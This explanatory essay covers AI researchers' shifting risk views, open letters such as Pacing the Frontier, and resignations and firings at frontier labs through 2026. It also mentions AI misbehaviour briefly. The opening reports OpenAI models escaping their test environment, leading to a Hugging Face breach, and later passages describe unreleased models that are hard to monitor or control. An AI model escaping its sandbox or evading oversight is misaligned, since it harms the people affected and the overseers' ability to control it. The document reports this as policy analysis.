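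By its own account, OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The earlier escapes may have looked minor. But by late July there was also a victim, and the whole industry was watching. If those made the difference, it took public embarrassment to change OpenAI's behaviour, even though the company already had private evidence of the same fault.

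People drew different conclusions from the breach. Many safety advocates saw it as a sign of worse to come once freely downloadable models caught up. Within days, a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta urged the US government not to ban such models, and dozens of companies formed an alliance to build open-source defences.

### Three people who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began warning about the technology. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed that. He changed his mind partly because he had come to suspect that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence. Identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, which human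 brains can't do.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, changed his mind the same year. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that human-level AI, which researchers had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. He has said that ChatGPT led him to take to heart safety arguments he had known for years.

A recent case is Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for long interviews with AI researchers. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how fast AI has advanced in mathematics.

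All three decided that powerful AI was closer than they had thought after each saw AI do something he hadn't expected so soon. But shorter timelines don't reliably cause alarm. LeCun saw the same models as Hinton and Bengio and kept dismissing the idea that AI threatens human survival. Famous changes of mind are also a biased sample, because researchers who saw ChatGPT and carried on as before rarely make the news.

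### Do arguments wait for evidence?

Arguments may fail until evidence arrives, but evidence alone has a mixed record of changing minds. Sceptics in the 2023 project asked for demonstrations, and some of Gates's interviewees said they would need to see problems in current systems before they would work on alignment. Yet in the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave the worst outcome a lower probability in 2023 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had appeared in between. People also drew opposite conclusions about open models from the Hugging Face breach.

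Alternatively, learning the arguments first may change how people interpret the evidence. A researcher who has never considered why an AI might resist control could see the breach as an ordinary security failure that better security would fix. Someone who knows the argument has a reason to expect more capable models to get past better security too. Bengio's account fits this explanation, since he knew the argument years before he took it to heart. But he is one person recalling his own past, and people who seek out safety arguments may already have been more inclined to worry.

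An experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose 2,000 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5% on average. In January, a random half attend a session on safety arguments and the rest attend one on something else. Both groups still average 5% in February. In June there is a serious incident. If the evidence alone changes people's estimates, both groups might rise to 8%. If the arguments prepared people to respond to the evidence, those who heard them might rise to 12% and the others to only 8%.

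In February the session looks like a failure whichever explanation is correct. The same is true of the forecasting studies, which measured opinion during the debates or soon afterwards. They are good evidence that argument doesn't quickly convert people who disagree, but they can't rule out a delayed effect.

A cheaper test would be to ask Gates's interviewees, who heard the arguments before ChatGPT existed, what they think now and compare them with similar authors from the same conferences whom Gates never interviewed. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who agree to a long talk with a stranger about AI may be unusually open-minded. But a large difference between the groups would be a reason to keep making the case inside labs even when the arguments seem to have no effect. If there were no difference, campaigners would do better to get incidents and test results published.

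### Pay, status and identity

Researchers also have personal reasons to believe their work is safe. It pays them, it earns them the respect of their colleagues, and many have spent most of their adult lives on it. Bengio has written that people, himself included, don't want to believe their own work could be harmful.

Gates's interviews offer only weak evidence of motivated reasoning. Academics were slightly more likely than people in industry to accept both safety arguments, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Researchers who accepted both also tended to be more highly cited, whereas one might expect those with the most standing in the field to defend it hardest. The interviews don't rule out motivated reasoning, since academics have careers in AI too and nobody's financial stake was measured.

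People who warn of catastrophe can be biased in the other direction, because they gain importance if they are right and some make their living from the warning. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be, which suggests that worried people misjudge opinion outside their circle.

Pay can also keep someone in a job without distorting their beliefs. Nora, the hypothetical researcher at Halden, puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%. If she resigned, she would lose her salary and unvested shares, and the risk might fall by a thousandth of a percentage point. She can fully accept the safety case and still decide to stay. Pay can also affect what people say. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how doing so would affect the company.

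Comparing people's private estimates before and after they sell their shares or move to a job with no stake in AI would help show which effect matters more. If the estimates rose afterwards, that would suggest the financial stake had been shaping their beliefs. If the estimates stayed the same but people became more willing to speak out or refuse work, they hadn't needed persuading, and offering legal protection or replacing lost pay would do more than another argument.

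## What researchers and staff have signed

Between March 2023 and July 2026, more than 100,000 people signed at least one of four public statements about the danger or the pace of AI. A 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and a 2025 call to ban superintelligence would both have halted work at the leading labs, and hardly anyone senior at those labs signed either. Many lab leaders did sign a one-sentence 2023 statement about extinction and the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which required nothing of their companies. There is no good evidence that any of the four changed a lab's training schedule.

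### Three statements from outside the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the most specific request. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every major developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange this quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the Institute replied that this point had come.

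Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, and The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers on the list. A day after the letter became public, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had said little about it.

Many of the signatories did not expect a pause either. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37, almost none of whom had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and another signatory hadn't read all of it. But they agreed that AI was moving too fast, and hoped the letter would push regulators to act, alert the public or help cautious companies justify slowing down. The 37 may not be typical, but their answers show that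 some people signed the letter without wanting the pause it demanded.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* noted Meta's absence. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worst fears and to see how many others shared them.

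Signing the extinction statement committed nobody to anything, and some signatories later joined companies developing AI. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed in 2023 as professors at Berkeley. When they signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, Song was a vice-president at Meta and Dragan was a vice-president at Google, where she leads work on AI safety. Their moves show that the 2023 signature predicts little about where a person will work. Both may still fear extinction, since someone with that fear could join a lab to make it safer.

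In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described its supporters as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right. Few employees of the labs signed. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) counted two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures.

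### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Many people, however, first heard of it as a demand to slow down now. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported less accurately that staff had urged the government to slow AI so that safety measures could catch up.

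Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter's wording clause by clause, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Their dispute is mostly about tactics. Mowshowitz shares many of Soares's fears, and says in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed the 2025 call for a ban.

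The statement opens by saying that AI could bring "a dramatically better future", but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares thought this absurdly mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or over 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers were this divided over its safety. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was the softest in the text.

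Soares called the next part "solid". It warns that automated AI research could move too fast for humans to control. Lab employees can see this automation first-hand. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that AI models do more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up progress.

The signatories then say that society "may need the option to buy time", partly to improve security and oversight and partly to deal with "emerging risks". This claim is heavily hedged, since a person can accept it and still believe the extra time will never be needed. Soares also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because readers could take it to mean another hacked company when the signatories meant human extinction. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated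 research "accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that version but thought the word "stop" would have lost the statement many signatures. He believed the drafters had left "emerging risks" vague on purpose, and he approved of that choice.

The signatories next cite the competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow alone, and the lack of tools for controlling the pace of the whole frontier. This explains why they address a government instead of their employers, but it understates what their employers could do alone. No company can set its rivals' pace, but each can delay its own training runs without new tools, and OpenAI had just paused some of its training after the breach.

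The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They set no deadline, propose no limit on the pace and ask nothing of the labs. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would also like labs to start designing these tools before the government gets involved. A preamble ties the request to existing work on monitoring model releases. Soares read it as an attempt to look in control, and Mowshowitz read it as a sales pitch to the White House.

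The statement doesn't specify the tools, but one possibility is a way to verify what labs report about their computation. Mowshowitz points to research, shared by Soares's institute, that found that anyone with a detailed enough record of a model's computation can reproduce its internal values exactly. An inspector could in principle rerun a sample of a data centre's reported work to check the report. This would cover only reported computation, so inspectors would also need a way to find hidden data centres.

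### What the signatories want

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "They don't want a pause." He said they worry about where the technology is heading and want the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

Comments on the *Pacing the Frontier* site partly support his view. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and said it might never be necessary. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the US to keep its advantage and avoid slowing while competitors advance.

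Others want much more than is in the text. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, said he was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI researcher, Geoff Penington, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder to find.

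Both accounts can be right, because Wildeford described the people he had spoken to, and fewer than one signatory in ten left a public comment. Even the most alarmed commenters mostly wanted a slowdown that included everyone, and none of those quoted here offered to stop work even if others continued.

Some people signed the 2023 pause letter without wanting the pause it called for, and some who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 wanted something far stronger. A signature shows that the person preferred having the text published to staying silent, so the totals are little evidence of how many would support a particular policy.

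### Who signed, and what share of the staff

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of signatories on the first day. The total eventually reached 1,386. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao. Amodei signed with four other Anthropic co-founders, among them Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the company's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

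On the first day, 1,116 of the 1,134 signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Mowshowitz found xAI's absence conspicuous. About a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous, so some employees evidently saw a risk in signing even though their bosses had signed.

Their employers mostly approved. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help build the tools for doing so. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were therefore hardly defying their employers, at least at these two companies. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI also signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download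 and run. A company can consistently support both, but freely available models would make it harder to pace the whole frontier, because no one can recall them.

The best-known estimates of how many staff signed come from the researcher Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz. Trask searched the list for each company's name on the evening of the launch and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
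|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are weak evidence of how many researchers signed. LinkedIn's totals include salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and anyone else who lists the company as an employer, perhaps even some who have left. If most signatories were researchers, the share of researchers who signed would be much higher than the table shows. But people in other jobs signed too, including Anthropic recruiters and account executives and an OpenAI lawyer. Google's figure is the least reliable, because its signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud, but the total of 10,219 is far too small to be Google's whole workforce.

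Suppose that Halden, the hypothetical lab, has 5,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, and that 300 employees sign. The headline figure is 6%, but the share of researchers who signed is 25% if 250 of the signatories are researchers and 5% if only 50 are. It's unclear from the real list which case is closer, because many signatories gave no job title and hundreds called themselves a "member of technical staff", a title that researchers share with other engineers.

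Who signed may matter more for slowing AI than the overall share who did, because a head of pretraining can affect the date of a training run in a way that a hundred account executives can't. Mowshowitz thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed.

### Stronger requests, fewer executives

The four statements suggest a trade-off between how much a text demands and how senior its signatories are.

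| Statement | Request | Support at the leading labs | What the labs would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models above GPT-4 for six months | A few researchers | Six months of frontier training |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Nothing specified |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban development until it is safe and the public agrees | Two employees of OpenAI and Anthropic | A goal that many of them openly pursue |
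| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US help in building tools for later pacing | 1,386 staff, including Anthropic's chief executive | Nothing until someone uses the tools |

These are only four cases, and they differ in other ways. AI was much more capable in 2026 than in 2023, and the breach had just frightened people. The organisers also matter, since executives may avoid a campaign group's letter but sign one that their own company helped to word. The most useful comparison is between March and May 2023, because little changed in those ten weeks. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were willing to say publicly that AI might cause human extinction, but not to ask for a six-month pause.

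Competition alone doesn't explain that. The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it believed the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to continue, so in the letter it asked them all to stop together, in a way that others could verify. An executive who wanted a joint pause could have signed without promising to stop alone. The three may have doubted that anyone could verify a pause, thought six months too short to be useful, or disliked joining a public rebuke of their own companies. They may also not have wanted a pause. Amodei still didn't want one in November 2026, when he called pausing undesirable in the essay that Lifland criticised.

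Mowshowitz thinks *Pacing the Frontier* was about the best compromise available, and that a bolder text would have lost important signatories. Soares was glad the statement existed but found it "a far cry from real candor" compared with what the danger requires. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such statements very useful because officials know they lack expertise and credible public signals give them cover to act.

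The bargain makes sense as a way to persuade a government, since officials can easily dismiss a demand that the industry's own scientists reject, but it does less to slow the labs directly. Amodei can delay an Anthropic training run without the US government's help, so his signature on a request to that government is little evidence of how much delay he would accept.

### Did any lab change its plans?

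The pause letter should be the easiest to assess because it set a period of six months. No leading lab announced a pause, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI before the six months were up. When the period ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) quoted its director, Anthony Aguirre, accusing AI companies of "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems. The Institute could point to legislative hearings and a surge of public concern, but the psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

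Even so, the letter could have had an effect that nobody saw. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that it was impossible to know whether companies would otherwise have rushed even faster, though he believed they had slowed. A lab could also have appeared to comply without being persuaded. In April 2023, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, and an outsider would have seen much the same thing if the letter had persuaded him. The Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to judge whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, but OpenAI hadn't published that number even for GPT-4.

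The extinction statement contained no specific request to labs, and its signatories' companies kept training larger models. They continued after the 2025 statement, and nine months later their employees were warning that AI research might soon be automated.

Events after *Pacing the Frontier* look more promising. OpenAI said in mid-August that it was slowing model development. In September, major developers backed Amodei's call for a slower pace (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*), and in November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed its next model. But according to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The breach also frightened many signatories, so it could have caused both the signatures and the slowdown. The statement clearly influenced vocabulary, because Amodei titled both of his essays *We Must Pace the Frontier*.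 In December, Mowshowitz (2026) was still asking in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* which concrete steps the phrase required.

It might also have worked by showing people at rival labs that they share a worry. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once everyone in the US and China can see that everyone else thinks AI must slow down. This matters in an assurance game, where each lab would slow if it trusted the others to do the same. But the list is only a start, because its signatories agreed on building tools, not on slowing down, and almost all of them work for four American companies.

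To show that a statement changed a lab's plans, someone would need to know what the plans were beforehand. Suppose 300 Halden employees sign a statement in July, and in September Halden moves a training run from October to December. An outsider would have to establish that October had been the real date, that the chips hadn't arrived late, and that managers had discussed the statement when they chose the new date. An embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a lab, could check all this. Comparing Halden with a similar lab where nobody had signed would also help. If that lab also postponed its run by two months, something that affected both labs probably caused the delays.

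Another reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employee letters succeed when they put pressure on management, and gave an example from OpenAI. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 90% of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The board had the power to reinstate him, and he was back within days.

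## What people have given up: resignations, dissent and refusals

Several people have given up senior jobs or valuable shares because they thought a frontier lab was handling AI's risks badly. That takes more commitment than signing a statement, and their sincerity is hard to doubt, but it is difficult to show that any of them delayed a model. The departures that changed the industry most led to the founding of Anthropic, a new rival to OpenAI. The most widely read resignation, Jacob Coxon's in September 2026, alarmed the public and Congress within days, but its effect on training schedules is unclear.

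### Leaving to start Anthropic

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice-president of research. Several colleagues who had helped build GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, left at about the same time, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a company that treated safety as part of building powerful models. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

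The founders gave up positions at a leading lab but kept doing the same kind of work. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years later, so losing them didn't obviously hold it back for long.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was one of the four directors behind the decision. Emmett Shear, who served as interim chief executive for a few days, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, another of the four, later accused Altman of withholding information from the board and misinforming it about safety processes. Safety was therefore part of the dispute, mainly because it was one of the subjects on which the directors no longer trusted him.

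More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Employees risked little by making the threat, because Microsoft had offered to hire them at matching pay. Staying without Altman could have lost them money, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many also admired Altman, and the directors had told them almost nothing.

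The letter is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's staff rejected caution, though it strongly suggests that they had power over the board. The directors had the legal authority to remove the chief executive, but they reversed the decision within five days because nearly everyone who could train a model was ready to leave. No lab's staff are known to have used that power to demand slower development.

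### The exits of 2024 and the right to warn

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, saying he was confident that the company would build safe AGI. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which plans to make superintelligence its first product. Jan Leike, his co-lead on OpenAI's research into controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned the same week that Sutskever left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. The company disbanded the team after the two men left, and by the end of May Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar work.

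Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had left OpenAI a few weeks earlier because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the news site Vox reported on it, and he kept his shares. He later founded the AI Futures Project.

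In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former lab employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. According to The Decoder, five former OpenAI employees signed by name and six current and former ones anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to let employees raise them in public. They also asked for protection from retaliation for employees who disclosed confidential information after other channels had failed.

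The letter contained no request to slow down and few details of wrongdoing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Secrecy agreements might explain the lack of detail, but outsiders can't tell whether employees have nothing more to reveal or aren't allowed to say more.

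Former employees have had more success when they asked someone with legal power to take a specific action. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that nine former OpenAI employees joined more than twenty other experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's plan to free its business from nonprofit control. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited discussions with both offices. The attorneys general were already looking at the plan, so the letter was at most one of several influences. It also concerned who controls OpenAI rather than how fast it works.

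The best-known resignations of early 2026 were not mainly about speed either. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. The same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years in pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. Leike, Kokotajlo and Sharma had all worked on safety or governance, whereas Coxon's job was to make models more capable.

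In seven posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

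He urged other researchers to call for different conditions but didn't tell them to quit. He was optimistic about pacing agreements between American labs, though he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Forlini (2026) objected in Fortune that he had failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. That is a little harsh, but he didn't say who would impose the ban or how.

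Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. This answers a common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are advertising. He probably gave up less than a long-serving employee would have, since he had been at Anthropic for four months at most. But he also said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

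The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Five days later, the software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. One person can account for several views.

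The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. In paddo's view, the posts spread so far because people still at the lab backed Coxon.

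Hubinger's reply can't fully explain why the posts spread, because they were already spreading when it appeared. His support probably did more to make the warning credible than to bring it to people's attention. The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the first post, and several accounts that follow AI policy shared it almost at once. The timing also helped, and Coxon himself thought the moment was right. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the previous Thursday, and on the day Coxon resigned it announced that an even more powerful model had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

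Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, and some had proposed bills. But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found little urgency among the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

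On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon called the essay a substantial step. They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy, since Amodei's version of pacing lets training continue and Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary.

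The resignation probably did not change Amodei's policy in four days, because other chief executives joined the call in the same news cycle, and that kind of support usually takes time to arrange. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had published his own call for caution two days before Coxon resigned. Coxon may have made Amodei publish sooner or more forcefully, but only someone who saw the earlier drafts could say by how much.

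The resignation also gave Coxon a platform. The speaker of New York's City Council asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of the biggest AI companies, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies denying the accusation.

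Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor advanced models. In their letter, the three said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

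Wang, a programme manager, gave a different account. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, its IT department had not acted on her request to remove that access, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about how hard OpenAI's newest models are to monitor.

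The three safety researchers OpenAI fired had all publicly called for pacing AI development or drawn attention to safety concerns in September. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the firings had nothing to do with the researchers raising safety concerns. The leader praised their work and agreed with their recommendations, which included embedding outside auditors in the company. But OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies they had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

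Both sides could be partly right. The three wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies on the breach investigation "in real time", and when policies are unsettled, an employee can break a rule while believing he is following it. An outside reviewer could check whether OpenAI has treated similar lapses the same way when the staff involved don't work on safety, but nobody has reported such a review. Colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess which conversations might get them fired, which could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

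### Doubts about unreleased models

Some dissent continues inside the labs, mostly in private. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

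OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down even to its own disadvantage, and pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Employees who object only to release are asking for much less than those who object to training, since a lab can still use a withheld model for research. The report doesn't show how large either group is.

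### What a departure changes

The most direct effect of a resignation is the loss of a worker. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 researchers at the hypothetical lab Halden resign, and replacing each takes four months. Halden loses 120 of its 12,000 researcher-months that year, or 1%, a delay of less than four days. If the 30 include the few people who know how to keep a very large training run from failing, the delay might be months. Most of those who have left over safety were not in that position. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab loses safety research and may release its models just as soon, with less testing. When someone like Leike moves from one frontier lab to another, the industry loses very little.

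A second worry is that departures leave a lab to its least worried staff. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, argues that worried employees slow their companies from within, so those who remain will move faster once they leave. This is plausible for someone who can block a release or insist on a test. It is much less plausible for a pretraining researcher like Coxon, because his fears didn't stop him from making models more capable, and an unworried replacement would do much the same work. The effect has not been permanent at OpenAI either. It lost many of its best-known safety advocates in 2024, but two years later its chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and Paul Christiano had joined its board.

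Public alarm has been the largest visible effect, but it is very hard to predict. Coxon told ABC News that he hadn't been hoping for a big response, and Sharma's warning seven months earlier reached less than a hundredth as many people. Coxon's case also suggests that resigning works better when others stay. Resigning let Coxon speak freely, while Hubinger could confirm the charge with authority because he had stayed.

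People who leave may also found a competitor. Anthropic is the clearest example, and Sutskever's company may become another. OpenAI itself began in 2015 partly because its founders feared what would happen if Google dominated advanced AI. In each case, people who worried about how others would build powerful AI set out to build it themselves. Anthropic's defenders can argue that a more cautious company at the frontier can make conditional offers to slow and show rivals that safety work is practical, and its staff did sign *Pacing the Frontier* in larger numbers than any other lab's. But a new lab near the frontier also shortens everyone's lead, so no company can pause for as long without losing its place. These departures have probably sped up AI development, though nobody can know what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic competing with it.

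### Why worried people stay

Many worried employees stay because they think they have influence. Someone who leaves can no longer see unreleased models or affect how the lab tests them. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), about a California AI safety bill, says the whistleblowers joined OpenAI to make its systems safe. But people can easily imagine influence they don't have. Leike had a senior title and a public promise of computing power, and he still said his team struggled to get it. A researcher who stays for this reason could write down a decision she expects to change within a year, and leave if she hasn't changed it.

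Others doubt that leaving would help, since the lab would hire someone else and its rivals would carry on. They are right that one researcher's departure usually has little direct effect on the work, but it may also affect colleagues and the public. Their doubt is also a reason for researchers to act together, because a lab can't quickly replace half of them.

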